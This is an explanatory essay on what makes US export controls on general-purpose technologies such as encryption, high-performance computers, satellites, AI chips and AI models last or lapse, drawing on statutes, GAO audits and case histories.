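# What Determines Whether Domestic Export Controls on a General-Purpose Technology Persist

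## What these controls are and what it means for one to last

An export control is a legal rule that forbids sending goods, software or knowledge abroad, or requires a licence to do so. Governments have mostly applied such rules to arms, and mostly in wartime, but they sometimes apply them to a general-purpose technology, one that firms use across most of the economy. Britain, for example, banned the export of textile machinery in the eighteenth century, and several prominent Americans, encouraged by Alexander Hamilton, tried to get round the ban (Congressional Research Service, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, 2021).

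The United States has had a peacetime system of export controls since 1949. The system has covered strong cryptography, fast computers, communications satellites and, since October 2022, the advanced chips used to train artificial intelligence (AI). Some of these controls lasted for decades. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed a control on two of Anthropic's AI models and withdrew it after 18 days, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Scholars, officials and exporters offer different explanations for why some controls last longer than others. These explanations also apply to newer proposals, such as a legal cap on the computing power a developer may use to train an AI model.

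### Licences, exceptions and deemed exports

Most US exports need no individual permission. In 2019, 13.7% of US exports by value were on the Commerce Control List, the government's catalogue of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. But the Congressional Research Service found that only 0.4% of exports, worth $6.3 billion, required a licence. Part of the gap arises because an item may need a licence for one country but not for another. The rest comes from licence exceptions, which are standing permissions to ship a controlled item without applying, provided the exporter certifies that the sale meets set conditions.

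The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs dual-use controls, reviewed 32,993 applications for goods that year. It approved about 85%, denied just over 1%, and returned the rest without action. The denial rate understates the effect of the controls, because exporters often don't apply when they know BIS will reject the buyer.

Each entry on the list has a classification number, a technical description and a reason for control. The description often includes a performance threshold, such as a key length or number of operations per second, above which the control applies. BIS can also control a sale based on its destination, end use or end user. Almost any American product may need a licence if it is going to a weapons programme, even if it is not on the list. US rules also apply to many products after they leave the country. A foreign firm generally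 needs permission to re-export a listed item if controlled American content makes up more than 25% of it.

BIS can act faster by writing confidentially to one company to inform it that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* (2026) explains this tool, which lawyers call an "is informed" letter. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security, an online journal of national security law.

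Under American law, technology can be exported without crossing a border. The legal definition in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export* includes the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats this release, called a deemed export, as an export to that person's home country. An American laboratory that teaches a visiting Chinese engineer how to make a controlled component may therefore need a licence. The bureau's *Deemed Exports* lists universities, research institutions and computer firms as typical applicants, and says that the rule does not apply to permanent residents. The deemed-export rule also does not cover object code, the form of a program that a machine runs. Much of a modern general-purpose technology consists of knowledge and software, so how far a control reaches depends on the exact meaning of "release".

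### Why a weapon is easier to control

A fighter aircraft has few makers and few buyers, and nearly all the buyers are governments. Its purpose is obvious from the object. American arms rules depend on this because they base the licence requirement on what the article is. Nearly everything on the State Department's munitions list needs a licence.

Officials can tell much less about a buyer's purpose from a fast computer. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006) points out that one machine can forecast the weather or simulate a nuclear explosion. The official who reads the application therefore has to judge the buyer, and later has to find out whether the buyer told the truth. In 1996 the United States tried to set a lower limit for military buyers in China and Russia than for civilian buyers there, but it gave up the distinction in 2000.

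The other difficulty is cost. Makers of a general-purpose technology sell mainly to civilians, so a limit meant for a few military customers can close off a large ordinary market on which the armed forces may also depend. In the 1990s, US officials held that profits from worldwide sales of chips and computers would fund research that would later benefit the military. *Knowledge Regulation and National Security in Postwar America* (2022), a history by Mario Daniels and John Krige, describes this reasoning. If the officials were right, a control that deprives American firms of foreign sales can also weaken the forces it is meant to protect. According to a review in Phenomenal World, Daniels and Krige separate military from economic motives too neatly. The record supports this criticism, since Congress first kept export controls after 1945 largely to hold down prices at home, when a ruined Europe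 and East Asia were bidding for American goods.

### Whose rule it is, and what it limits

A domestic control is one that a state sets under its own law, whether or not other states do the same. Four groups of governments also agree on common lists of items to control. Each group has between 35 and 48 members, and most entries on the Commerce list come from these common lists. Three of the groups deal mainly with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and with missiles. The fourth, the Wassenaar Arrangement, covers conventional arms and general dual-use technology.

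An agreed list takes effect only through each member's own law, and some groupings restrict their members more than others. CoCom, the Western committee that coordinated controls on exports to the Communist states from 1949 to 1994, let members block one another's sales. Wassenaar, its successor since 1996, has no such veto, so after one member refuses a sale and reports the refusal, another may still sell the same product to the same buyer. The U.S. Code requires the President to seek other governments' cooperation in making their controls consistent with American ones "to the extent possible", but he can impose controls without it.

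Export controls also differ from limits on making or using a thing at home. An American firm may build, sell and run a computer in the United States that it may not ship to Beijing. A cap on training compute, by contrast, would bind domestic developers even if they never dealt with a foreigner. The two kinds of rule burden different people and so create different opponents. But an export control can also disrupt domestic use. When Commerce told Anthropic in June 2026 to keep foreign nationals away from two of its models, the company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice and switched the models off for everyone, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

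### The American statutes

The Arms Export Control Act of 1976 gives the President authority over arms exports. State Department officials maintain the munitions list, issue licences and decide whether disputed items belong under State or Commerce. They can impose a control by adding an item to the list and lift it by removing the item. For the largest sales, the executive must notify Congress in advance, usually by 30 days, and the sale goes ahead unless Congress passes a law to stop or change it. Which department controls an item can matter more to an exporter than any threshold. *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (National Research Council, 1996) reports that in 1996 most cryptographic products with keys longer than 40 bits were still on the munitions list, among items "inherently military in character", and left it only if the State Department agreed.

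A series of laws has governed exports of dual-use goods. The Export Control Act of 1949 allowed the President to restrict exports for three reasons: short supply at home, foreign policy and national security. Today's regulations still include all three. The executive branch decided what to control, and the Act largely exempted those decisions from public comment and court review. Congress set the Act to expire in 1951, then renewed it repeatedly, mostly without amendment, for almost twenty years.

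By the late 1960s American controls were stricter than the allies', and exporters complained that European and Japanese rivals were taking their sales. Congress replaced the old law with the Export Administration Act of 1969, which for the first time directed officials to consider foreign availability, meaning whether buyers could get a comparable product, in sufficient quantity, from a supplier outside the control. The President could still restrict a product that was available abroad, but he had to tell Congress why. Congress rewrote the law in full in 1979, and the present regulations developed from that version.

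These Acts kept expiring. When the 1969 Act lapsed in 1976, President Gerald Ford kept the controls in force under the 1917 Trading with the Enemy Act. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets a President who declares a national emergency regulate nearly all foreign economic transactions. Presidents used it to maintain the controls during short gaps in the 1980s and early 1990s, and then for most of the period from 1994 to 2018. The order that Clinton announced to Congress in August 1994 (*Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*) continued "all rules and regulations" under the lapsed Act, except where they conflicted with IEEPA's limits. During these years the President could impose, alter or drop a dual-use control by order, and Commerce could do so on his behalf.

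Few people in government were satisfied with this. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 107-10* (2001) called IEEPA "a poor instrument" for keeping up export controls indefinitely, because its penalties were lower and the arrangement had been challenged in court, particularly over the confidentiality of licensing information. Congress revived the 1979 Act from November 2000 to August 2001 to give itself time to replace it. The Senate then passed a new bill 85 to 14, but the House version went no further than its committees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Export Administration Act* (2010), and the controls again rested on emergency powers. The rules stayed in force even though Congress failed to renew the Act for most of a quarter of a century, so an expiry date in a statute is weak evidence that the controls under it will end.

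The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 has no expiry date, and it kept the existing regulations in force until Commerce changes them. Congress also told the executive to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security and to require, at a minimum, a licence for exporting them to countries under an American arms embargo, which include China. The chairman of the House committee that handled the bill named AI and advanced semiconductors as examples of such technologies. Commerce moved slowly, and by June 2021 it had controlled only a small number of narrow items, including software for analysing geospatial images and certain cryptographic algorithms meant to resist quantum computers.

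Under the 2018 Act, Commerce can impose or withdraw a control by publishing a rule or writing to a company, without a vote in Congress. The Act also shields most of these decisions from ordinary court review. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy review licence applications, and disputes among them can go to the President. Other parts of the executive branch can write the rules that Commerce issues. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November 2026 rule on remote access to AI chips, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

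Congress can take the choice away from the executive by writing a control into statute. It has ordered the denial of satellite exports to China (Congressional Research Service, 2020). In the National Defense Authorization Act for 1998, it also limited the President's power to loosen controls on fast computers. To raise the performance level at which exporters to China or Russia had to give advance notice, the President had to justify the change to Congress in writing and then wait six months. Only Congress can repeal such provisions, although a President can propose that it do so.

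### Four measures of persistence

A control can last by any of four measures, even after it has failed by the other three. The rule may still be in the statute or the regulations (law). It may still cover as many products, buyers and countries as before (scope). Officials may still carry out inspections and punish violations (enforcement). And the control may still keep foreign buyers from getting the technology, or make them wait longer and pay more for it (effect).

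Imagine a state that requires a licence to export any industrial laser above 100 watts. Its firms export 1,000 such lasers a year. After three years, the trade ministry exempts sales to thirty friendly countries, which buy 600 of the lasers. Two years later, it also exempts sales to civilian factories anywhere else, which buy another 380. The wording of the 100-watt rule hasn't changed, but only twenty lasers a year now need a licence. If the ministry never visits the factories that claim to be civilian, it can't tell how many of them are. And if a firm in a neighbouring state starts selling the same laser without restriction, refusing licences for the remaining twenty won't stop those buyers from getting it.

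Real controls have weakened in much this way. The Obama administration moved less sensitive parts and components from the munitions list to the Commerce list and created a licence exception for low-risk destinations. The two departments' combined licensing cases fell from 104,133 in 2010 to 71,294 in 2018. Exceptions did more damage in CoCom, where the common list remained in place after losing much of its force. *U.S. Export Controls Across Time* (Alter, 2025) quotes the political scientist Michael Mastanduno, who argued that members compromised an unconditional embargo by accepting a procedure for exceptions, which they later used to win export markets.

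An export control can be law without ever being enforced. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set worldwide licensing terms for AI chips and for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not formally rescind it until November 2026, 22 months after it was issued, with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). According to that document, the government never enforced the rule.

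The scope of a control that depends on a performance threshold is hard to judge, because the technology improves even when the threshold stays the same. In 1992 a computer above 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) needed an American export licence. By March 2002 the threshold for China and Russia was 190,000 MTOPS. The control had loosened almost a thousandfold in absolute terms, but some of the increase only kept it aimed at unusually fast machines. Ordinary new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS by 2004, so a government that had kept the 1992 threshold would have been requiring licences for ordinary office computers.

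Effect is the hardest of the four to establish because it requires guessing what the buyer would have had without the control. McLoughlin and Fergusson see CoCom's impact in the "woeful state" of Soviet-bloc technology that came to light after 1989. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a centrally planned economy might have fallen behind in computing even without an embargo.

### Four explanations and seven cases

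There are four competing explanations for why some controls last. The first is that a control ends once the technology has spread enough for buyers to get a comparable product from a supplier the control doesn't cover. The second is that a control ends under pressure from exporters, when the firms that lose sales organise and win over officials or Congress. The third is that duration depends on legal form, so a control lasts when undoing it takes a new statute or an international agreement, and ends quickly when one official can revoke it with a letter. The fourth is that duration depends on perceived threat and bargaining, so governments keep a control while they fear the country it targets, and trade it away when they want something that country can give.

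The explanations are hard to separate because the causes they propose tend to occur together. In the early 1990s, foreign computer makers were catching up, American firms were lobbying for relief, and the Soviet Union, the main target of the controls, no longer existed. Cases with only some of these causes are more useful for telling the explanations apart, and the seven below vary a good deal in which causes were present.

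| Case | Start | Main loosening or tightening | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong cryptography | Cold War, on the munitions list | Move of most commercial products to Commerce in 1996; broad release of retail products in January 2000 | On the Commerce list; most exports go out under a licence exception |
| Fast computers | US–Japan agreement of 1984; US licence line at 195 MTOPS in 1992 | Repeated increases, to 190,000 MTOPS for China and Russia by 2002 | Still on the list, with a much higher threshold in a newer unit |
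| Communications satellites | Cold War, on the munitions list | Move to Commerce in 1996; return to the munitions list in 1999; most back with Commerce from 2014 | Mostly on the Commerce list; denial for China by order of Congress |
| Intrusion software (tools for breaking into computers) | Wassenaar list, December 2013 | Broad US proposal of 2015, never adopted; narrower Wassenaar text in 2017 | US rule in force since 2022, with a wide licence exception |
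| CoCom | 1949 | Growing use of exceptions in the 1970s and 1980s | Ended in 1994; the looser Wassenaar Arrangement took its place in 1996 |
| AI chips | October 2022 | AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, never enforced; new limits on remote access in November 2026 | In force |
| AI models (Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5) | 12 June 2026 | Exemption for selected users of Mythos 5 on 26 June | Withdrawn on 30 June 2026 |

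## The view that controls end when the technology can be had elsewhere

The simplest explanation for why an export control ends is that it has stopped working. A licence refusal hurts only a buyer who has no other supplier. If a Japanese firm will sell Beijing a computer that an American firm may not, the Chinese buyer still gets the machine and the American firm loses the sale. The Japanese firm also earns money to spend on its next model, so the control may help it overtake its American rival. On this view, officials eventually notice and drop the control. Colin Powell reasoned this way in January 2001, at his confirmation hearing for Secretary of State. He told senators that high-performance computers were all over the world and that "if we don't sell them, somebody else will", according to Wagner's *Clinton Revises Computer Export Control Regulations*.

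Dan Hoydysh, who spoke for a coalition of computer makers, argued that even someone who thinks China extremely dangerous should want to drop a control that keeps nothing from China, because officials who spend time on pointless licences have less time for the sales that matter. His testimony appears in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Export Control Implementation Issues with Respect to High-Performance Computers* (2000).

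The view also predicts that a control will last for as long as its targets can't find a comparable product outside it.

### A legal test for foreign availability

Congress wrote this reasoning into law in stages. The 1969 Act only required officials to consider foreign availability, and the Nixon administration had little interest in loosening controls for that reason. Wallerstein and Snyder write in *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* that the administration preferred to relax controls selectively in return for better Soviet behaviour.

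The U.S. *Export Administration Amendments of 1977* barred the President from imposing national-security controls on goods that he found to be available abroad without restriction, in significant quantities and in comparable quality, unless he had adequate evidence that going without the control would harm national security. If he kept the control on those grounds, he had to start talks with the supplying governments to end the foreign availability. Amendments in 1985 limited the talks to at most 18 months, after which the Commerce Department could no longer require a licence if they had failed.

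The fullest account of the procedure in use is GAO's *Export Controls* (1988), an audit by the General Accounting Office, which examines the executive branch for Congress. A firm, a trade association, an advisory committee or Commerce itself could start an assessment. Commerce then had to establish four things about the foreign product:

- its quality was comparable to that of the American one;
- buyers in the Soviet bloc could actually obtain it;
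- it did not come from the United States, and so lay outside American controls;
- the supply was large enough to meet the bloc's military needs.

Staff collected brochures, questioned manufacturers and went to trade fairs, then sent a draft to the Defense Department. A finding that the technology was available abroad removed the licence requirement for trade within the non-communist world. For sales to the Soviet bloc, the State Department first had to win agreement in CoCom.

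Wafer saws, which cut silicon wafers into chips, were the first product to get through the process. Commerce published its finding on 8 July 1986 and lifted controls on exports outside the bloc six days later. CoCom took another eight months to agree, including two months in which Commerce and Defense disputed the cables instructing the American delegation.

Commerce decontrolled few products after that. By July 1987 it had begun 35 assessments and finished nine. Two led it to decontrol wafer saws and a type of infrared detector. In three others, including one of floppy disks, it decided that the existing rules already required no licence. The remaining four were negative. Later that year Commerce also decontrolled some ship propellers and certain machines for wiring chips.

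Most of the evidence suggests that the count was low because the procedure was too slow to establish foreign supply, though the four negative findings suggest that such supply was rare. Finished cases took 16 months on average, against the 90 days Congress had envisaged, and some unfinished ones had run for almost four years. GAO found Commerce reluctant to publish over Defense's objections, although the law required it only to consult Defense. Defense often disputed positive findings and had never opposed a negative one. The count excludes 38 less formal reviews that Commerce carried out for its annual revision of the control list, which offered another route to decontrol.

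The procedure is still in the regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security undertakes to decide an exporter's claim within five months, but it expects few claims. An undated Department of Commerce notice, *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request*, put the number of respondents at two, with about 255 hours of work for each. A trade association won a finding for plasma etching equipment, which chip makers use. Even then, the bureau's next step was to propose that Wassenaar members remove the item from their common list, according to Visual Compliance's *foreign availability determination anisotropic plasma dry etching equipment*. The government closed this route for strong cryptography. The Export Administration Regulations' *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* exempt encryption products that moved from the munitions list in 1996, so surveys of foreign encryption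 products could not force a decision.

### Computer limits up to 1998

High-performance computers are the main case for this view. Early machines were easy to control because they were large, makers built few of them, and buyers depended on the maker for long-term support (Johnston, *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, 1998). The United States and Japan, the two main producers, agreed in 1984 to coordinate sales to other countries.

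By the late 1980s smaller machines could reach similar speeds. In 1993 the Clinton administration raised its definition of a supercomputer from 195 to 2,000 MTOPS. Japan protested that Washington had acted alone and raised its own definition only to 1,500. The United States then lowered its figure to 1,500 in 1994, after what Johnston describes as vociferous lobbying by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

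Commerce and Defense then commissioned a study from Stanford University. Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart concluded in 1995 that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too widespread to control, and that computers of 7,000 MTOPS would be too widespread by 1997. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) sets out their reasoning. Computers become harder to control as they get smaller and cheaper, as sales grow, as dealers take over selling them from the maker, and as owners learn to upgrade them without help. A model is beyond control after about two years on open sale, because customers start replacing it and the maker no longer knows where the old units go.

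The new policy took effect in January 1996 with *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) from the Bureau of Export Administration, which later became BIS. Officials expected computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to be widely available within two years, and judged that machines of 10,000 or more had a significant number of strategic uses. They sorted every country into one of four tiers.

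| Tier | Examples | Licence needed in 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Australia | None |
| 2 | South Korea, Poland, South Africa, much of Latin America | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | Russia, China, India, Pakistan, the Middle East | Above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers; above 2,000 for military and weapons buyers |
| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan, Syria | Sales essentially forbidden |

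The Commerce Department approved 395 computer licences in fiscal year 1995 and 42 in 1997. Exporters now had to decide for themselves whether a Tier 3 buyer was civilian, which determined whether a 5,000-MTOPS machine needed a licence.

Some of them judged badly. In February 1997 Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, announced that his ministry had obtained several computers for the Chelyabinsk-70 nuclear weapons laboratory from the American firm Silicon Graphics without an export licence. According to press reports, they ran at about 4,500 MTOPS, more than twice the military limit. The company said Russian officials had told it the machines were for environmental science, although the laboratory's website mentioned its work on nuclear explosives.

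Illegal shipments of IBM computers also reached a Russian weapons laboratory. GAO counts 17 computers, and in July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 violations and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million. McLoughlin and Fergusson count 16, at the site where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb. After two years of talks, Russia agreed to move the computers to a new commercial computing centre in the same town.

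Congress tightened the control in November 1997, through the annual defence bill. A firm that wanted to sell a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country had to notify Commerce first. If any of several departments objected within ten days, the sale needed a licence. Officials also had to visit every such computer after delivery. The visits were less useful than Congress had hoped, because an inspector could confirm that a machine was in the right building but not what it was computing. China refused the visits until June 1998, and by January 2002 the backlog of inspections was about 700.

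### Computer limits from 1999 to 2005

The licence limit for civilian buyers in Tier 3 didn't change for three and a half years, then rose five times in 31 months.

| Date | Tier 3 limit, civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Multiple of previous limit |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | – |
| August 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 |
| October 2000 | 28,000 (now for military buyers too) | 1.4 |
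| January 2001 (announced) | 85,000 | 3.0 |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 |

Computers were improving throughout the standstill, so the spread of the technology can't explain the timing by itself. The scandal over the Russian sales and the new law that followed it both came during that period.

That law's six-month wait applied to the level for advance notice but not to the licence limit. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) raised the civilian licence limit to 12,300 MTOPS at once, while the notice level stayed at 2,000 until January 2000. For almost six months, an American firm could sell a 10,000-MTOPS server to a Chinese bank without a licence, but only after notifying Commerce and waiting to see whether anyone objected. The same thing happened after the Bureau's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) set the licence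 limit at 28,000, since the notice level did not rise to match it until February 2001.

Computer makers wanted Congress to cut the six-month wait to 30 days. Congress shortened the wait in October 2000, and by January 2001 a higher Tier 3 limit was subject to a 60-day review.

On 10 January 2001, ten days before leaving office, the Clinton administration raised the limit to 85,000 MTOPS and merged Tier 2 into Tier 1. It also announced that a review begun in 1999 had found "no meaningful or effective control measures for computer hardware" that could cope with changes in technology and the market, as quoted in IT World Canada's *U.S. government throws in towel on computer export limits*. Officials considered clustering the greatest difficulty, because a buyer who can't get one fast computer can link many slower ones, and the necessary networking equipment was improving quickly.

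The control nevertheless stayed in force. Clinton said he was keeping it because the 1997 law required him to, and recommended that the next administration ask Congress to repeal the requirement. In May 2003 the House rejected a repeal amendment by 217 votes to 207. The Bush administration had meanwhile raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS, reportedly so that a common type of server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors could be exported to Tier 3 without a licence. By 2004 the control affected only a small part of the trade. The United States exported $780 million of computers and components to China in calendar 2004, while licence applications for computer equipment, technology and software for China totalled $35 million in fiscal 2004.

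MTOPS, the measure used in the controls, counted the operations that processors could perform in theory. It left out the speed of memory and of the connections between processors, which often determine how fast a real program runs. By 2001, GAO, the Defense Science Board and a Washington research centre had recommended abandoning it. In December 2005 the Wassenaar members replaced it with adjusted peak performance, which counts high-precision additions and multiplications in trillions per second. Critics had objected beforehand that a unit based on trillions of operations would only replace one measure of speed with another. But the new measure let governments keep limiting the largest scientific machines after they had stopped trying to control office servers.

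### How long a fixed threshold lasts

From January 1996 to January 2001, the Tier 3 limit rose about twelvefold, from 7,000 to 85,000 MTOPS. That is 3.6 doublings in 60 months, or an average of one about every 17 months.

Ordinary computers were improving at a similar rate. According to Wagner, Intel rated the Pentium III, a processor common in personal computers at the start of 2001, at about 930 to 2,630 MTOPS across versions. If the top rating had doubled every 17 months, desktop computers would have reached about 11,400 MTOPS three years later, which is within the actual range for new desktops in 2004.

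The same arithmetic gives the life of any fixed threshold. Let *T* be the threshold, *P* the performance of an ordinary product today, and *d* the time that ordinary products take to double in performance. An ordinary product reaches the threshold after a time

*t* = *d* × log₂(*T* ÷ *P*)

where log₂(*T* ÷ *P*) is the number of doublings between the product and the threshold. The 85,000-MTOPS limit was 32 times the rating of the fastest Pentium III, which is five doublings. At 17 months each, a single ordinary processor would have needed about seven years to reach it. The old limit of 28,000 would have lasted a little under five years. Tripling the threshold therefore bought only about 27 months, because each doubling of *T* adds just one more period of *d*.

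Under this test, the 1996 military limit of 2,000 MTOPS was already obsolete by 2001, because a single processor, the fastest Pentium III, exceeded it.

These figures assume one processor per machine. If a buyer can link *n* processors, the formula becomes *d* × log₂(*T* ÷ *nP*), and every doubling of *n* shortens the threshold's life by one period of *d*. Added together, the ratings of 33 of the fastest Pentium IIIs matched the 85,000-MTOPS limit on the day Clinton announced it. Adding ratings overstates a cluster's performance because the processors lose time exchanging data, but some tasks divide well enough that the loss is small. Algorithmic progress also shortens a threshold's life by reducing the number of operations a task needs.

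The formula may also explain why the legal test for foreign availability was of so little use here. At the pace of computers in the 1990s, a product's performance would have nearly doubled during a 16-month assessment. If the President had then used the full 18 months for talks with foreign suppliers, it would have improved fourfold in total before the control had to end. The executive didn't need the procedure anyway. GAO points out that a President could loosen a control without analyzing foreign availability, and Clinton's officials raised the computer limits that way.

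### Who else was selling in 1998

GAO did such an analysis in 1998, and its results are the best evidence against the view. Using the definition in the Export Administration Act, GAO examined whether a Tier 3 country could buy a computer above 2,000 MTOPS from a foreign source without restriction, and concluded that such machines were not readily available.

Subsidiaries of American firms dominated sales overseas, and they had to obey American rules. Three Japanese companies competed worldwide, but two of them reported no sales to Tier 3 and the third gave figures GAO could not use. A German company had made several sales to Tier 3, but a British one had never sold outside the European Union. Japan, Germany and Britain all had controls similar to the American ones.

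The Tier 3 countries could not make up the difference themselves. American officials believed that China's own machines reached about 2,500 MTOPS, and they could not confirm China's announcement of a 13,000-MTOPS machine. India's reached about 2,000. An Energy Department official said Russia had never built a computer faster than that, and observers placed Russia three to ten years behind the West.

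On this evidence, the American limit for civilian buyers, 7,000 MTOPS, was well above anything foreign suppliers freely offered. The Russian purchases support this. Russia's atomic energy ministry first tried to buy American computers openly, but Washington refused the licences. If the ministry had had a good supplier outside the United States, it would have had little reason to get round American law. Mikhailov boasted that the Silicon Graphics machines were ten times faster than any previously available in Russia, which suggests that the control had been holding his laboratories back.

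Commerce replied that GAO was using an outdated "Cold War concept". It argued that markets had become too open for a count of foreign manufacturers to show whether anyone could control a product. It added that many military tasks ran well on slower machines, so access to fast computers was not a decisive constraint. GAO asked for the research behind the claim about military tasks and received none. A June 1998 Energy Department study partly supports Commerce, since it found personal computers adequate for the simple weapons of a new nuclear state. But it also found that faster machines could do much more for an established programme with test data, above all China's.

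GAO could not establish whether unlicensed American computers were being re-exported from Tier 1 countries, and foreign officials said they did not enforce American rules on such re-exports. A Chinese institute with no foreign manufacturer to buy from might still have obtained an American computer through a dealer in Europe.

### Foreign supply and the American mass market

A controlled technology can become easier to get because firms outside the control learn to make a comparable product (foreign supply), or because the controlling country's own firms sell so many units through so many dealers that nobody can track them (a mass market). Much of the disagreement between GAO and Commerce came from treating these two developments as one. A bill before the Senate in 2000 listed them as separate grounds for decontrol, but advocates of looser rules often used "available" for both. The dispute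 over Chinese AI chips is mostly about foreign supply.

Computers became more available in the 1990s mainly through mass-market growth. Harold Johnson of GAO told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that officials were right to say that computing power was spreading at home and abroad. But this was partly because the United States did not generally control processor exports, and most of the suppliers were American. A firm could ship 3,500-MTOPS processors to a civilian buyer in China or Russia without a licence, along with most of the other parts for a four- or eight-processor server. The government then cited this availability, which its own lenient policy on chips had helped to create, as a reason to relax the limit on computers.

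India's experience is similar. In 1990 the American company Cray applied to sell India a supercomputer. The deal collapsed in 1993 after a long review, and by then India had developed its own supercomputer, which it marketed in competition with Cray. A US Chamber of Commerce official called the case "a horror story". Supporters of the control answered that it had delayed India's nuclear weapons work, and that India would not have needed to build a machine if it could have bought one elsewhere. The Indian supercomputer series that GAO examined in 1998 also ran on American microprocessors.

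Hoydysh told the same Senate hearing that American firms did face serious foreign competition, since four of the ten largest server makers were foreign. That is good evidence of lost sales in open markets, but it doesn't establish foreign availability in the legal sense, which depends on whether those four would sell to a controlled buyer without restriction. Exporters still had a reasonable complaint about the legal test. Richard Lehman, who led a trade lobby, argued in 1993 that a firm can't prove foreign availability until it has already lost much of its market, so officials should act on forecasts.

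The administration did act on forecasts. Johnson said that it set the July 1999 limits to match servers with four and eight Pentium processors that Intel was expected to release a year later. A government that acts on forecasts spares its firms the loss, but it also removes the control before anyone can check the forecast.

Some critics rejected the principle as well as the evidence. Gary Milhollin, who directed the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, objected that a state may have good reason not to arm a dangerous buyer even when its refusal changes nothing. He applied the Senate bill's criteria to North Korean rocket motors. Several countries were buying them, the price was not excessive and the supply was sufficient, so on his reading the bill would have freed American firms to export rocket motors too. Hoydysh replied that the President could still override any decontrol.

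The distinction also affects what a government can do about availability. If the technology is available from foreign suppliers, the government can try to persuade them to adopt the control, as Washington did with Japan in 1984 and as the 1977 law told Presidents to attempt. This can take years. After 1978 the United States insisted on international safeguards for all its nuclear exports, and Johnston reports that European and Russian exporters took 12 years to adopt the same policy. Diplomacy could have done little about a mass market of American products. Washington would have had to restrict its own chip and computer makers' ordinary foreign sales.

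## The view that controls end when the firms that lose sales organise

The American chip and computer makers that would have lost those sales had lobbyists. According to the second explanation of why controls end, a control lasts while the firms that lose sales because of it are weak or divided, and ends once they organise, whether or not foreign buyers could have found the product elsewhere.

### Concentrated costs and scattered benefits

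An exporter that loses an order because of a control knows the customer, the price and often the rival that made the sale instead. The public's benefit is much harder to observe, perhaps a foreign army that is a little weaker ten years later or an attack that never happens. The economist Mancur Olson argued in the 1960s that a small group whose members each have a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have a little at stake.

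Suppose a control costs ten firms $50 million a year each, and makes 330 million people safer by an amount worth $2 a year to each of them. The benefit is $660 million and the cost is $500 million, so the country should keep the control. But a firm or a citizen has a reason to campaign only if

*p* × *v* > *c*

where *v* is the amount that firm or person has at stake, *p* is how much their own effort changes the chance of winning, and *c* is what the effort costs. If one firm's campaign raises the chance of repeal by two percentage points, it is worth $1 million a year to that firm, which pays for several lobbyists. A citizen with the same influence would gain four cents by defending the control. Officials therefore hear mostly from the firms.

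The firms' stake also tends to grow. When a threshold stays fixed while ordinary products improve, more sales need a licence each year and more firms have a reason to complain. Lobbying and foreign supply both tend to increase as a control ages, so it is hard to separate the effect of lobbying from the effect of the technology's spread.

Export controls on a general-purpose technology draw opposition from the firms that use it as well as those that make it. Nearly all the buyers of a fighter aircraft are governments, so its maker lobbies more or less alone. But a bank with branches abroad wants the same security software in all of them, and a laboratory may need deemed-export licences before its foreign staff can work on a project. Such users can be more persuasive than the makers, since nobody can accuse them of just wanting to sell more. Users like these supported the software industry's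 campaign against the encryption limits of the 1990s.

Users don't always object, though. They can still buy the product at home, and an export control may make it cheaper there. After 1945, Congress used controls to hold down domestic prices, which gave American buyers a reason to support them. The users most likely to side with exporters are those who work across borders.

### Two coalitions on China policy

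Hugo Meijer's *Trading with the Enemy* (2016) is a history of how exporters and officials have fought since 1979 over US controls on exports of military-related technology to China. Meijer drew on 199 interviews, declassified papers and diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks published.

Meijer found that by the 1990s a pro-trade coalition, which wanted access to the Chinese market, had become part of a larger group that he calls the "run faster" coalition. According to Scott Kastner's review of Meijer's book in *The China Quarterly* (2016), this group reasoned that American controls increasingly put American firms at a disadvantage because other countries were less willing to restrict sales to China. Military technology was also becoming more commercial, so a policy that hurt American high-tech firms would eventually hurt the armed forces too. The coalition concluded that the United States should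 help its firms stay ahead of foreign rivals, even if some technology reached China as a result. Its members included officials and analysts who cared mainly about security. According to Meijer (2015), in *Actors, Coalitions, and the Making of Foreign Security Policy*, the coalition aimed to preserve America's military and technological lead over China.

Meijer calls the other side the Control Hawks. According to Alter, Meijer finds them mainly in Congress, backed by some think-tank analysts and some current and former Pentagon staff.

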